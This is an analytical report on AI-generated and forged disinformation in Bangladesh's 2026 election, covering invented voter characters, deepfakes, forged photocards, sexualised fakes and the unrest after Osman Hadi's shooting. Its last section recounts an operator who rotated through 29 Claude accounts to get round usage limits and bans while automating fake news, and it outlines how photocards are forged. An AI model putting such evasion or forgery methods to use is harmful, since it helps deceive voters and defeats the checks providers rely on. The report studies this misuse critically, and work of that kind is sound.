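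*‘Flood’ of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election* (Sajid and Dubey, 2026) describes what may be one of these clips, in which an AI-generated Hindu woman alleges that Hindus have been told to vote for Jamaat or face exile to India. If a Jamaat supporter made the video, it was intimidation. But an opponent of Jamaat could have made it to accuse the party of threatening Hindus, and the word "alleges" suggests that the woman is complaining about the threat. Activate Rights seems to have understood its examples differently, as minority voices urging people to vote a certain way to avert the threat.

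Knowing which page first posted each clip would help settle the matter, but not completely, because supporters of one party often reposted another's videos. Until that is known, it would be unfair to count these clips as threats by Jamaat's side. It would also be wrong to treat them as evidence that anyone really threatened Hindus, because the only witness is invented.

A Hindu viewer who believed the woman would have heard that her family's safety depended on the result, whatever the maker's purpose. The fear had some basis in real events. In December 2025 a crowd in Bhaluka, Mymensingh district, beat the Hindu garment worker Dipu Chandra Das to death over an accusation of insulting Islam, hung his body from a tree and burned it. Police later found the accusation false. Munmun found in *AI video spreads claiming Hindu youth in Bangladesh begging for life* that an Instagram account run from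 India then drew four million views with an AI-made video of a Hindu youth begging for his life, though the video did not ask for votes.

### Support meant to embarrass

The clips of women in bikinis saying they will vote for an Islamist party look like endorsements but hurt the party. A conservative voter who takes such a clip literally may be put off by the party's apparent supporters, and a viewer who gets the joke laughs at the party.

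Some clips only pretend to support a party, which makes it hard to count the clips on each side. A researcher who sorted videos by what the characters say would count the bikini clips as pro-Jamaat. Bubun and Ayon avoided this problem by sorting pages instead of clips. A video in Toma's collection is harder to classify. She lists it among the religious appeals of Jamaat's supporters, but its line "Jamaat is selling tickets to heaven" sounds like something an opponent would say to mock them.

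The Hindu endorsements carried a similar risk for Jamaat. The maker presumably meant the vermilion and conch bracelets to show that the party was open to everyone, but hardline supporters could have taken them as a sign that it was becoming less strict. Nobody appears to have studied how Jamaat's voters reacted.

### What the comments reveal about belief

Most of the evidence that viewers believed in these characters comes from the comments, some of which are much better evidence than others. "Alhamdulillah Bhalo" shows that its writer liked the message, but not that they thought the Hindu speaker was real. "You are brave", which Jago News quotes from the replies to Uttarbanga Television's Hindu characters, is stronger evidence, because only a real person would be taking a risk by speaking out. A reply that Abrar and Islam found under a clip of a village woman who calls Jamaat's scales the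 symbol of justice is also stronger evidence, because the commenter addressed her as "little sister", said that Allah had given her an understanding of religion, and wished her well.

Some clips included a request for approval. The police officer with the invented survey ends by telling everyone to say "Alhamdulillah" and share the video widely, so viewers who left pious replies may have been doing little more than following instructions. Tabassum quotes a YouTube user who praised God, called the officer's statement "right words" and thanked him. That user probably believed the officer was real, but a Jamaat supporter pleased by the forecast might have written the same thing without thinking much about whether he was.

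Other viewers recognised the fakes. Under the video of the Hindu character, which had 2,700 comments, a user named Md Reazul Hassan wrote "AI Video." Bubun and Ayon saw the same mixture of praise and warnings on other pages. The warnings don't show how many people recognised the fakes, because many viewers who spot one will scroll on without saying so, and the people who run a Facebook page can hide or delete comments.

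Bubun and Ayon suspected that bots wrote much of the praise for the Hindu character. Counting bot comments as evidence of belief would overstate how many people were fooled, although friendly replies from bots may persuade real viewers that other people find the speaker credible.

Even sincere comments come from a small and unrepresentative group. The army-uniform video had about one comment for every 400 views, and the commenters probably already cared about the party. Sumon Rahman, a media scholar at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh, told Abrar and Islam that people tend to believe AI content that favours their own side and then share it. If he is right, most of the comments come from committed supporters and are weak evidence of how undecided voters reacted.

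A better test would be to show the clips to a representative group of voters and ask whether the soldier, the police officer or the Hindu woman was a real person. Prothom Alo wrote in its January report that nobody had researched what share of viewers believed such videos.

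## Fake videos and images of real politicians

People who made deepfakes of politicians used a face viewers already knew and could exploit or damage that politician's reputation, while people who invented voters had to create characters viewers would trust.

### The Rahman family as campaigners

Some of the fakes showed people asking for votes that they probably did want. Abrar and Islam found AI videos in which Zaima Rahman, the daughter of BNP leader Tarique Rahman, delivers promotional messages and asks people to vote. In another, she appears to announce that Fatema Begum has legally joined the family and that Tarique Rahman has accepted her as his sister. Fatema Begum was the longtime companion and aide of Tarique's mother, the former prime minister Khaleda Zia, who died a few weeks before official campaigning began. Fact-checkers found that Fatema had only stayed on as Zaima's companion.

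Raso describes a video in which Tarique's wife, Zubaida Rahman, asks for votes for BNP and offers financial help on Zaima's behalf. The request for votes misrepresents her very little, since she presumably did want people to vote for her husband's party. The offer of money is more serious, but the maker's purpose is hard to guess because the offer could embarrass BNP as easily as help it, and it resembles the bait in an ordinary online scam.

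Global Voices describes fake still images that show Tarique Rahman digging a field with a spade beside a constituent and shaking hands with children at events he never attended. A real photograph of a politician in such a scene may also be staged, but it shows that he was there.

Another fake image showed a huge procession for Mamunul Haque, a candidate of the Jamaat-led alliance in Dhaka, and drew more than 63,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares. Prothom Alo's *News of election-related lockdown are false* put the probability that AI had generated it at 98.6 per cent.

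Fakes of Khaleda Zia showed her in conflicting states of health. In some she walked freely despite her serious illness, which suggested that BNP still had its old leader. Afreen, in *Video of ailing Khaleda Zia asking for prayers from hospital is AI-generated*, examined a YouTube video from 7 December 2025 in which Khaleda Zia lies in a hospital bed, talks about being taken to London, asks the nation for prayers and gives a message about elections. Its maker may have wanted to win sympathy for BNP, or just to get views.

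### Foreign leaders as witnesses

The Awami League had no candidates, so its supporters made fakes about its right to take part. In a reel from 10 January, a supposed news presenter says that the US government is doing all it can to return the party to power and has summoned Bangladesh's national security adviser, Khalilur Rahman, to tell him so. The video then cuts to Donald Trump, whose faked voice calls for a "free, fair, and inclusive" election in which the Awami League takes part. Diplomats often use that phrase, which probably made the invented demand more plausible.

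Bubun and Ayon found five posts claiming that Trump, the United States or the United Nations wanted the Awami League in the election. Few people seem to have engaged with them. All 17 AI items that the two reporters collected from pro-Awami League pages and profiles together drew 11,800 reactions, comments and shares in their first day, an average of about 700 each.

Global Voices describes a deepfake of Mahathir Mohamad, the former prime minister of Malaysia, endorsing Hasina as Bangladesh's legitimate leader. Mahathir left office in 2020, so his endorsement would not have committed Malaysia to anything. The video's maker may have wanted only to give Hasina's supporters the apparent approval of a famous Muslim statesman.

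Other fakes were meant to discredit people by showing them with foreigners. One AI image showed the Bangladeshi activist Pinaki Bhattacharya in a secret meeting in Delhi with Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser. No such meeting took place. Many Bangladeshis resent Indian influence, so being seen with Doval would have harmed Bhattacharya.

Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt*, a review of influence operations in three elections, describes an AI video in which a man presented as a retired Pakistani lieutenant colonel, Muhammad Azmat Ullah Shah, tells Bangladeshis not to vote for Jamaat. The maker may have thought that criticism from a Pakistani officer would hurt a party that opponents call loyal to Pakistan. Graphika does not establish whether Shah is a real person, so the video could be a deepfake or show another invented officer.

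Fake videos continued to circulate after the vote. One from March 2026 appears to show Tarique Rahman, by then prime minister, saying that the country needs Sheikh Hasina again. BSS's *AI-generated video falsely attributing remarks to PM Tarique Rahman identified* (2026) reports that he never said it. Such an admission from the Awami League's main rival would have helped the party more than praise from Trump.

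### Ridicule and false news

An AI video that Prothom Alo checked in January shows NCP candidates Hasnat Abdullah and Sarjis Alam dancing shirtless in lungis, the wrapped cloth that many Bangladeshi men wear at home. The maker only makes them look silly and doesn't accuse them of anything. The clip is closer to a cartoon than to a false report, because viewers who know the dance is fake can enjoy it just as much.

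Md Abdul Alim, a former member of the Election System Reform Commission, thought videos that humiliate a candidate were more dangerous. He told Prothom Alo that the candidate's supporters would not tolerate such a video and that violence could follow. The newspaper did not link the dancing clip to any violence.

False news about a candidate can do more direct damage, because voters may act on it. Abrar and Islam found AI videos claiming that Tasnim Jara had left the NCP to join BNP. Jara had left the NCP, but she was running as an independent in the Dhaka-9 constituency. A supporter who had heard about her resignation could easily have believed the videos and concluded that she had dropped her own campaign.

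Several similar fakes needed little or no AI. In *Claim that Hasnat Abdullah joined Awami League is false*, Munmun examined a 13-second video in which Abdullah looks excited while people around him chant Sheikh Hasina's name. The original recording had different slogans. In the last days before the vote, a video announced that Rumeen Farhana, an independent candidate in Brahmanbaria-2, had withdrawn. Prothom Alo found that someone had recut a news report about another candidate in the same constituency, Ziaul Haque Mridha, who really had withdrawn. The Farhana video was made with ordinary editing, even though AI had improved greatly since 2024, when a deepfake spread the same kind of lie about an independent candidate in Gaibandha-1.

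Captions added to real footage can also change what a politician seems to say. NCP leader Nahid Islam held a press conference about an attack on a colleague, which he blamed on the BNP. He said his side would give the rest of its response "on the streets and at the election". Someone added captions that turned this into a threat to drive Tarique Rahman out of the country, as the uprising had driven out Hasina.

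The EU Election Observation Mission found several viral manipulated videos alleging that BNP candidates had assaulted women. At least 1,000 posts repeated the claim, and late in the campaign pro-Jamaat accounts used it to present Jamaat as the protector of women. The observers do not say how many of the videos involved AI.

### Sexualised fakes of women

On 17 December 2025, a page or profile aligned with the Awami League posted a fabricated picture of Tasnim Jara sitting close to Sarjis Alam on a bench. The caption presented it as a photo that had already gone viral. The picture was not explicit, but it implied an affair.

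Bubun and Ayon found that pro-Awami League accounts attacked other prominent women with AI-generated content suggesting loose morals or sexual corruption, sometimes by showing them in compromising situations with male colleagues. The targets included Fatima Zuma, a student union leader at Dhaka University, and Tahrima Jannat Surovi, an activist in the 2024 uprising.

The bench picture and the dancing video both falsely depicted Sarjis Alam, but the bench picture probably threatened Jara more than either threatened him. Dilshana Parul, an NCP candidate, said in Dhaka Tribune's *Female candidates face rising cyber harassment ahead of Bangladesh polls* (2026) that male politicians are criticised over corruption or policy, while women are attacked over their character. She said that online abusers had singled her out for wearing a headscarf, and that they included BNP supporters, leftists and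 women who call themselves progressive. Her account suggests that the abuse came from well beyond the Awami League's small online following.

Activate Rights reported that people also used generative AI to make explicit images of female candidates, according to The Assam Tribune's *AI misinformation influenced Bangladesh polls* (2026). It also found that women received a disproportionate share of online abuse, although they made up only four per cent of candidates. The newspaper does not give the number of images or explain how the researchers measured the abuse, so the report is better evidence that the problem existed than of its size.

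About 80 of the roughly 2,000 candidates, or four per cent, were women. Jamaat and 30 other parties nominated no women, and seven women won seats. Party leaders choose the candidates, so online abuse cannot explain most of this shortage, but it may have affected which women were willing to stand.

In an earlier study, Activate Rights reviewed 64 fact-checks from August 2024 to September 2025 and identified 17 women whom abusers had targeted persistently, according to Prothom Alo's *Online violence against women increases with their presence in political space*. Thirteen were prominent in their own right, including three NCP leaders, a BNP leader, an adviser to the interim government and three actresses. The other four were relatives of well-known men, including the daughter of the interim leader's press secretary.

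The abusers used face-swapped images, deepfakes, forged photocards, sexual rumours and threats against families. One of the women told the researchers that she now had to think carefully about every public statement and felt constant pressure to withdraw. The study included only cases that fact-checkers had verified and that had spread across several platforms, so it describes severe campaigns and cannot show how many women in politics face abuse.

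Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) reported that explicit AI videos of several female leaders circulated widely around the January 2024 election. In *How female candidates faced cyberbullying during DUCSU election*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues documented abuse of women running for Dhaka University's student union and warned that candidates in the national election might face the same. Build Up's *Bangladesh* (2026), a study of social media in the first half of January 2026, recorded a surge in gendered abuse of female candidates as campaigning started.

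The EU observers report that only one activist filed a complaint with the authorities and that most of the women candidates who suffered such abuse apparently spoke about it only to the media. For this they cite the Dhaka Tribune article, which quotes several candidates but gives no number of complaints, so the figure of one may come from the observers' own interviews.

The observers blame low trust in the police's ability to investigate. Few people know that digital harassment is a crime, and the police lack standard procedures and specialised training for enforcing the law. Women who knew the law had other reasons to doubt that a complaint would help. IANS's *Cyber Abuse Against Women Shadows Bangladesh's Digital Dream* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of complaints about online harassment led to no action. That figure covers women in general, not candidates.

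Nabila Tasnid, another NCP candidate, did report that opponents had torn down her banners. The authorities asked her for photos or videos of this happening, which she took as a sign that they were not on her side. A woman reporting a sexualised fake would have had the image as evidence, but she would have had to show it to the police. With the vote weeks away, a candidate could reasonably have decided that a complaint would draw more attention to the picture and come too late to help her.

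### Forged photocards

A person can forge a photocard by saving a genuine one, replacing the headline or quote, and posting the result with the newsroom's logo, colours and portrait unchanged. Someone altered an unrelated Prothom Alo card this way to make Jamaat's leader, Shafiqur Rahman, appear to boast that his party ran on money from banks it had taken over.

The false quotes often matched what a politician's opponents already suspected. Two forgeries in the style of the broadcaster Jamuna TV suggested that BNP was soft on the Awami League. In one, Tarique Rahman refuses to run unless the barred party can run too (Arpa, *Fake Jamuna TV photocard circulates, claiming BNP won't join election without AL*). In the other, BNP's Salahuddin Ahmed invites the Awami League to return to politics through an alliance with BNP (Arpa, *Fake Jamuna TV card claims BNP open to forge alliance*). Jamaat's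 opponents suspected its leaders of still being loyal to Pakistan, and Raso lists false claims that they would introduce Pakistani laws and stop celebrating Victory Day, which marks the end of the 1971 war.

The false quotes attributed to Jamaat's Syed Abdullah Muhammad Taher appeared under the logos of both Somoy TV and Channel i. Reports from two newsrooms are normally stronger evidence than a report from one, because each has had its own chance to check the remark, but a single forger can put the same quote under two logos in a few minutes. Global Voices argues that the quotes were more credible because they appeared under several trusted brands. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on readers.

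Some misleading cards start as jokes. A parody page called "Janina TV" published a card claiming that Muhammad Yunus, the interim leader, had told the army to open fire if disorder broke out at voting centres. The page's name sounds like Jamuna TV and means roughly "I don't know" in Bengali. Its description included a warning not to take its posts seriously, but people who saw only the card did not see that warning.

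Most of this disinformation is made without AI. During the 2024 uprising, cards with forged media logos already made up at least 16 per cent of the disinformation in one analysis, according to Global Voices' *How online disinformation fuels religious, ethnic and sociopolitical tensions* (2024). Of the 220 items of disinformation that Dawn reports on from the 2026 campaign, 75 relied on forged documents or invented quotes, and 58 involved deepfakes or other AI content. Raso's later review covers 1,185 political falsehoods from 11 December to 20 February. Nearly half concerned the election, and AI had generated or altered only about 12 per cent of those.

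### What the review of 72 cases counts

Global Voices gives the most detailed breakdown of AI fakes about politicians and parties, based on a study of 72 fact-checked cases between December 2025 and February 2026. The article does not name the study or explain how its researchers sorted the cases. Raso's percentages work out to roughly 70 AI cases over almost the same period, so the two sources may draw on largely the same fact-checks and, if so, do not independently confirm each other.

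In the review, 49 per cent of the cases, or about 35, involved false activities and statements. False quotes, mostly on edited photocards, made up 28 per cent, which matches the 20 cases of fake quotes mentioned elsewhere in the article. The two categories may overlap, since a false quote is also a false statement. The article doesn't describe the remaining cases, which number about 17 if the categories are separate and more if they overlap.

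BNP was the main target, with 47 cases, followed by Jamaat with 13 and the Awami League with six, for a total of 66. The article describes several forged cards of Nahid Islam but gives no total for his party, the NCP. The six remaining cases may concern the NCP, the interim government or the election itself. It is unclear from the article whether one case can count against two parties.

It also treats the 47 BNP cases as attacks, although its main examples include the flattering fakes of Tarique Rahman with the spade and with the children. The number therefore measures how often BNP figures appeared in these fakes and probably overstates how often opponents attacked the party. Some of the Jamaat cases are doubtful for a different reason. In one, hackers took over a leader's account and posted comments in his name, which they could have done without AI.

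### Who can deny a fake

Fakes of named politicians are easier to contradict than fakes that show invented voters or police officers. Rumeen Farhana was still campaigning in Brahmanbaria-2, where any reporter could find her. Jamuna TV could say whether it had published a card, and fact-checkers could compare the captioned video of Nahid Islam with what he had said at his press conference.

A denial works less well against sexual rumours. Tasnim Jara could say that she never sat on that bench with Sarjis Alam, but she would have to bring up the alleged affair, and some people would first hear of it from her. Denials from abroad are also unlikely for small fakes, since the White House has little reason to answer a Facebook reel with a few hundred reactions.

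Whether anyone can deny a fake also affects whether it is counted. A fact-checker can test a false quote from Tarique Rahman against his speeches, and his party has a reason to report it. There is much less evidence for checking a video of an old man praising BNP in a market. Collections of fact-checks, including the 72 cases, therefore probably overstate the proportion of fakes that show real politicians rather than invented voters. Abrar and Islam instead reviewed everything that 21 Facebook pages and profiles and their linked accounts posted in two weeks, and found more than 800 AI videos.

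Better AI will probably widen this gap because it will leave fewer visible mistakes, such as a bent finger or a misspelt sign. Fact-checkers do not need these mistakes to identify a deepfake of Nahid Islam if they can compare it with the original press conference. When a video shows an invented voter, however, such mistakes and any hidden watermark are often the only evidence.

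## Fabricated images after the shooting of Osman Hadi

On the afternoon of 12 December 2025, masked men on a motorcycle shot Sharif Osman Hadi in the head as he rode in a rickshaw in Dhaka. Hadi led Inqilab Moncho, a platform founded by people from the 2024 uprising, and planned to run for parliament as an independent in Dhaka-8. DW (2025) and Prothom Alo's *Interim government writes to Meta seeking action against inciting content* both date the shooting to 12 December. Global Voices dates it to 11 December, which is almost certainly a mistake.

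An air ambulance took Hadi to Singapore on 15 December, and he died there three days later. Police named Faisal Karim Masud, a former leader of the Awami League's student wing, as the main suspect. But a senior officer said the police had no concrete evidence linking any party to the murder, according to Hillis's *Killing of Sharif Osman Hadi Followed by a Wave of Online Misinformation* (2025). People online posted false evidence against Jamaat, BNP and India.

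### Tea with the suspect

On 14 December, an image spread that appeared to show Shadik Kayem, vice-president of Dhaka University's student union, having tea with Masud. Kayem comes from Shibir, Jamaat's student wing, so the picture suggested that someone on Jamaat's side knew the gunman. DigiBanglaTech's *Fake Feeds Flood Social Media After Sharif Osman Hadi Shooting, Says FactWatch* (2025) reports that FactWatch found the entire image was AI-generated. Global Voices writes that the picture would have a major influence on the election, but gives no figures for its reach or evidence that it changed anyone's vote.

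Another image supposedly showed a suspect without his mask. The caption described it as a CCTV picture and the man as the younger brother of one of Hadi's friends. Several detection tools indicated that it was AI-generated. An image model can only invent a plausible face for a masked man, so anyone using the picture to find the gunman would have been looking for the wrong person.

FactWatch also debunked a six-second AI video that supposedly showed the attacker being arrested while fleeing by train to Sylhet. In the video, the hand holding him did not belong to anyone visible.

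Other AI images showed Hadi opening his eyes in his hospital bed, though he had not woken up. Their makers accused no one and may only have wanted attention, but the images gave his supporters false hope.

### Forged evidence against Jamaat and BNP

Forged photocards made the accusations more directly. One carried the logo of the broadcaster RTV and cited the Dhaka police commissioner as saying that the attackers were linked to Jamaat and Shibir. RTV's real card used the same photograph but reported only that police had identified the people who shot Hadi. Another forgery, in the style of BBC Bangla, blamed Shibir and claimed that it wanted Hadi removed so that Kayem could be nominated.

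The RTV forgery fooled Ruhul Kabir Rizvi, one of BNP's most senior officials, who cited it at a party event in Dhaka. He later expressed regret for what he called an "unintentional mistake". This is the best-documented effect of any fake about the shooting. His audience heard a false murder accusation from him, whether or not they had seen the card.

On 28 December a forged card with Channel 24's logo quoted the same police commissioner as saying police had found that BNP leader Mirza Abbas was involved in the murder. In *Fake photocard quotes DMP Commissioner, falsely links BNP leader Mirza Abbas*, Afreen found that the channel's real card said only that the commissioner would reveal the names of those involved. The forgery had 78 shares when she wrote. Abrar and Islam also found AI videos from the first half of January accusing Abbas, but they do not say how many people watched them.

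As the election approached, altered cards bearing the name of the news site Barta Bazar carried the accusation, by then about two months old, that Jamaat had sponsored the attack.

### Fakes after Hadi's death

Hadi was known for criticising Indian influence in Bangladesh, and some of the fakes blamed India for his death. In one video, an Al Jazeera reporter appeared to confirm Indian involvement in the killing. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, ran the clip through several detection models, most of which rated both the picture and the sound as very likely AI-generated. Another video claimed France 24 had reported that Indian intelligence hired the killers. Hillis traced its footage to an August 2024 report about Noah Lyles winning the Olympic 100 metres.

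FactWatch and Rumor Scanner found an AI-edited image of a dog on Hadi's grave, an AI-generated picture of his funeral, and videos of women wrongly identified as his sister and his wife. DigiBanglaTech's *Fake Photos, Fabricated Footage Flood Social Media* (2025) describes these and several others. Most had little to do with the election. The dog image insulted Hadi's memory, and the funeral picture added nothing that viewers could not see in the live broadcast.

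In March 2026 Indian police arrested Masud and an associate in West Bengal, and fake images began circulating again. Islam's *Photo showing Juma with Osman Hadi murder suspect is AI‑generated* examined a picture of Masud with Fatema Tasnim Juma, another Dhaka University student leader. It used the same idea as the picture of Kayem having tea and had drawn just over 400 reactions. Tabassum found that the newspapers Jugantor and Inqilab had also illustrated the arrests with an AI-generated picture of the two men in custody, so readers who checked the picture against either paper would have found it there.

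In July Bangladesh was still waiting for India to respond on extraditing the suspects, according to BSS's *Bangladesh awaits UAE, India response on Benazir, Hadi murder suspects' extradition* (2026). The deadline for a further investigation report slipped again on 27 September, bdnews24.com reported in *হাদি হত্যা মামলা* (2026), or "Hadi murder case". The long delay has allowed for new accusations.

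### The night of 18 December

News of Hadi's death reached Dhaka at about 9:40 p.m. Within hours, mobs set fire to the offices of Prothom Alo and The Daily Star, the country's two leading newspapers.

The most detailed account comes from The Daily Star and Dismislab, which analysed 3,064 Facebook posts from 13 to 19 December. Prothom Alo (2026) republished their investigation as *Mob attacks on Star, Prothom Alo scripted*. Both newspapers were attacked and have an interest in showing that others could have prevented the attacks, but the investigation gives the times and wording of many posts.

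The first widely shared call for violence that the researchers found was posted on 15 December, while Hadi was still alive. Someone in an anti-India Facebook group with 68,000 members posted a photograph of the Prothom Alo building marked with a red cross and called for the destruction of "Indian agents". The same day, a moderator of a larger group wrote, "Burn the offices of Prothom Alo and Daily Star."

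On the night of the 18th, at least nine more direct calls appeared between 10 and 11 p.m. A small group gathered outside Prothom Alo at about 11:15, and the attack began half an hour later. In the 45 minutes before it began, people posted another 34 calls for violence against the two papers.

At midnight Elias Hossain, a Bangladeshi influencer in the United States, wrote, "Come to Prothom Alo, everyone. Half the job is done." The post drew nearly 77,000 reactions, comments and shares within an hour. At 12:20 he told his followers to go to The Daily Star. Within four minutes a mob was throwing stones at the building, and the staff ran to the roof. Attackers broke in and set fire to the first three floors, and the crowd turned back fire engines. The smoke trapped 29 journalists and other staff until after 4 a.m.

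Nobody died at either newspaper. Prothom Alo reported that it could not print the next day's edition, the first such interruption in its 27 years, and that its website was offline for nearly 17 hours. Mobs also attacked two cultural organisations, Chhayanaut that night and Udichi the following evening. The Committee to Protect Journalists and six other groups called for an independent investigation (CPJ, 2025).

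Hossain and Pinaki Bhattacharya, an influencer in France, had campaigned against the papers for more than a year before the shooting. BOOM reports that both repeatedly alleged, without evidence, that the papers worked for India's foreign intelligence agency. In November 2024, crowds gathered outside both papers' offices for several days, and Bhattacharya announced a ceremonial cow slaughter there as a protest. He made no direct call for violence on the night of the fires.

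### The letters to Meta

At 7:13 p.m. on 19 December, the Bangladesh Telecommunication Regulatory Commission (BTRC) sent Meta an urgent letter. DigiBanglaTech's *BTRC Flags Meta Delays Over Violent Facebook Content* (2025) reports that the regulator blamed slow removals for giving people time to mobilise further violence. The regulator said Meta had not answered several urgent requests in time, and asked for stricter enforcement, better moderation in Bengali and closer monitoring until the election. The BTRC says it reported 165 pieces of content to social media platforms during the violence.

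The National Cyber Security Agency sent a similar letter the same day. *Bangladesh writes to Meta for strict content monitoring until election* (2025) names three senior Meta employees among the letter's recipients. In the published accounts, both letters concern calls for violence and approval of Hadi's killing, not AI images.

The Daily Star and Dismislab report that Meta had already taken down Hossain's page that afternoon, but Dhaka Tribune's *Meta removes Ilias Hossain’s Facebook account over incitement* (2025) says his page and profile disappeared on Friday night. By either account, Meta acted more than 12 hours after the fires. Many of the other posts were still online in late January. Meta did not answer The Daily Star's request for comment.

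Faster removals by Meta would not have prevented the state's own failure to protect the buildings. The investigation found that police and soldiers stood by during the attacks. A senior police officer later said that intervening might have led to live fire and police deaths, while the Dhaka police commissioner blamed a traffic jam.

Amnesty International wrote to Meta on 10 February, two days before the vote, to ask how it would keep Facebook from contributing to human rights abuses. Meta replied that it could not answer within the two weeks Amnesty had allowed. Amnesty's *Meta’s content moderation delays risk fuelling real-world violence* (2026) warns that Facebook's recommendation systems may spread inflammatory posts further because people react to them. Amnesty relies on The Daily Star and Dismislab for the link between the posts and the December attacks, so its report does not independently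 confirm that link.

### Did the fakes lead to violence?

Incitement on Facebook and violence in Dhaka are well documented, but it is harder to show that the posts caused the attacks. The Daily Star and Dismislab found a "clear link", based mainly on how closely the attacks followed the posts in time and target. They quote no attacker who says he went because of a post. One student who posted that it was the newspapers' "last day" told The Daily Star that before posting, he had seen people on the streets and knew what would happen next.

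The timing of the posts relative to the attacks also differs by building. Hossain cannot have started the attack on Prothom Alo, because his first call came 15 minutes after it began. He could have drawn more people to The Daily Star, but the mob arrived within four minutes of his post and had probably already set out. The evidence that posts contributed is stronger for Chhayanaut, which one user listed as a target, with its address, almost two hours before the fire there. Threats against Udichi circulated for most of a day before anyone attacked it. Whether or not the posts caused the attacks, they gave the police ample warning.

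Four months later, police had identified many of the attackers and online inciters but not whoever planned the attack on Prothom Alo, according to Prothom Alo's *Attack on Prothom Alo, Daily Star, Chhayanaut* (2026). If the planners organised it in person or in private messages, the public posts may have mattered less than they appear to.

There is no comparable evidence for the AI images. The Daily Star and Dismislab mention no AI content, and the early fakes do not explain the mobs' choice of targets. The tea picture and the forged cards blamed Jamaat's side, while the mobs attacked newspapers they considered Indian agents. The Al Jazeera deepfake blamed India, but it used footage that the channel published on 19 December, after the attacks had begun.

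Nayanika Mookherjee, an anthropologist at Durham University, reviews several explanations for the attacks, including incitement by YouTubers abroad, anger that the newspapers had not shown Hadi enough respect, and resentment that they had flattered Hasina in their coverage. AI fakes are not among them. The crowd that killed Dipu Chandra Das the same night acted on a false rumour.

This does not rule out a role for the images. The researchers collected posts by searching for the names of the newspapers and cultural organisations, so they would have missed the tea picture unless it was posted with one of those names. The fakes may also have kept people angry about the shooting. Bubun and Ayon monitored Facebook from 14 December to 14 January, a period that includes the attacks, and describe none of their 97 AI items as a call to attack anyone. Their sample is incomplete, but it suggests that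 people mostly used AI to praise and smear parties, while the calls to burn buildings were ordinary text.

Abdul Alim described a different kind of violence to Prothom Alo, warning that an AI video humiliating a candidate could provoke the candidate's supporters. Such a video would not need to call for an attack. Alim was describing what could happen, not a case he knew of.

The closest known case to what Alim feared came after the election. In April 2026, students from BNP's student wing and Shibir clashed at Shahbagh police station in Dhaka, amid tension over a Facebook screenshot about Prime Minister Tarique Rahman and his daughter Zaima. Views Bangladesh reports that the University of Dhaka then ordered a student to explain his part in circulating the screenshot, which was allegedly an AI-made fake. The report does not establish that the screenshot caused the clash, and a screenshot is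 easy to forge without AI.

The fabricated image of the suspect's unmasked face posed a more immediate danger. With Hadi in hospital and the gunman still free, the image alone could have led a crowd to attack a man who happened to look like the picture. No such attack is known.

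## Fake news for the barred Awami League and false claims from India

Fact-checkers usually find a fake after it has spread, but Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, can sometimes catch one earlier because it can see what people ask Claude to write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a person in Gaibandha District, in northern Bangladesh, who used Claude to mass-produce invented Bengali news stories that promoted the Awami League and smeared its opponents. The company calls the operation GTG-54006. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its internal label for people it catches misusing AI.

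### One operator, 29 accounts

Anthropic does not name the operator, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. The Bangladeshi newspaper Manab Zamin (2026) reports that this went on for about 16 months. The operator kept returning after being banned, but it is unclear how many of the accounts Anthropic closed during that time.

A program did most of the work. It prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 picture descriptions. Claude cannot generate images, so the operator probably gave the descriptions to another company's model. Further steps turned the text into narrated videos and scheduled them for YouTube. The operator also wanted to supply a continuous cycle of livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy.

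Spoken news suits that audience better than photocards, which people have to read. But a video scheduled a month ahead cannot respond to the day's events, so the operator needed stories that would still sound like news weeks later, such as sweeping accusations. The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents and of bringing in Taliban-style rule. They targeted BNP, Jamaat, the interim government, student protest leaders and the "National Citizens Committee", which probably means the NCP.

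Anthropic reported at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts. All three totals match exactly 100 batches, so the company may have calculated them from the number of batches instead of counting each item. Over 16 months, 300 stories is fewer than five a week, while Uttarbanga Television posted roughly one AI video a day in the weeks before the election.

Unusually, the operator's messages are direct evidence of intent to deceive. The operator called the output "fake news", wanted it "hot and aggressive" and simple enough "so even village people understand", and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have examined these messages, so the evidence depends on the company's account.

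Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League directed or funded the operation. Some of the stories also suited India's interests, but the company found no evidence that any state was behind them. The operator may have been a committed party supporter working alone, or may have hoped to earn money from the livestreams, a motive Anthropic does not discuss.

### Whether it was part of the campaign

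Anthropic says only that it disrupted this operation between December 2025 and August 2026. If the operation ran for 16 months, as Manab Zamin reports, the operator must have started by about April 2025. The operator would have been active throughout the election campaign if Anthropic stopped them in August 2026, but would have missed it if they were stopped in early December 2025.

The operator's targets included the interim government, which gave way to an elected one after the February vote, so the operator probably wrote at least some of those attacks before then. Some overlap with the pre-election months is therefore likely, but this does not show that the operator was trying to influence the vote. Anthropic names Moldova and Kenya, not Bangladesh, in its examples of operations timed to elections.

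### What "Category Three" means

Anthropic rated the operation on the Breakout Scale, which was developed at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and measures how far an influence operation's content spreads across communities and platforms. The lowest of its six categories, Category One, covers content that stays within a single community on a single platform. Anthropic put a batch of fake grassroots posts in Kenya in Category One, and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose material aired daily on FM radio in Category Four.

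GTG-54006 received a Category Three rating because investigators saw videos matching its output on several Bangladesh-focused channels and profiles on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. They could not identify the channels that published the full output, and they found no evidence that it reached an audience beyond those accounts.

The rating looks a little high on those facts. Anthropic rated an operation in Malaysia with about 1,000 fake accounts only Category Two, reasoning that its material appeared on several platforms but had not spread to authentic communities. The same reasoning seems to apply in Bangladesh if the Gaibandha operator ran all the channels. Category Three would fit better if other people with real followers had picked up the videos. Anthropic does not establish which happened.

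Anthropic does not say how many views GTG-54006's content received, and most of the content it found across its influence operation cases drew little or no engagement from real users. The intended audience was also hard to reach online, since only slightly more than a third of people in rural Bangladesh had internet access.

### Why the reach figures differ so much

The pro-Awami League pages that Bubun and Ayon followed on Facebook had a small audience too. The 11,800 reactions, comments and shares on their 17 AI items were less than one per cent of all engagement in the sample. Ten of the 17 were meant to discredit the people who had replaced Hasina's government or helped remove it, including advisers to the interim government, student coordinators and NCP leaders. Others, such as the fake Trump video, presented the party as strong or about to return to power.

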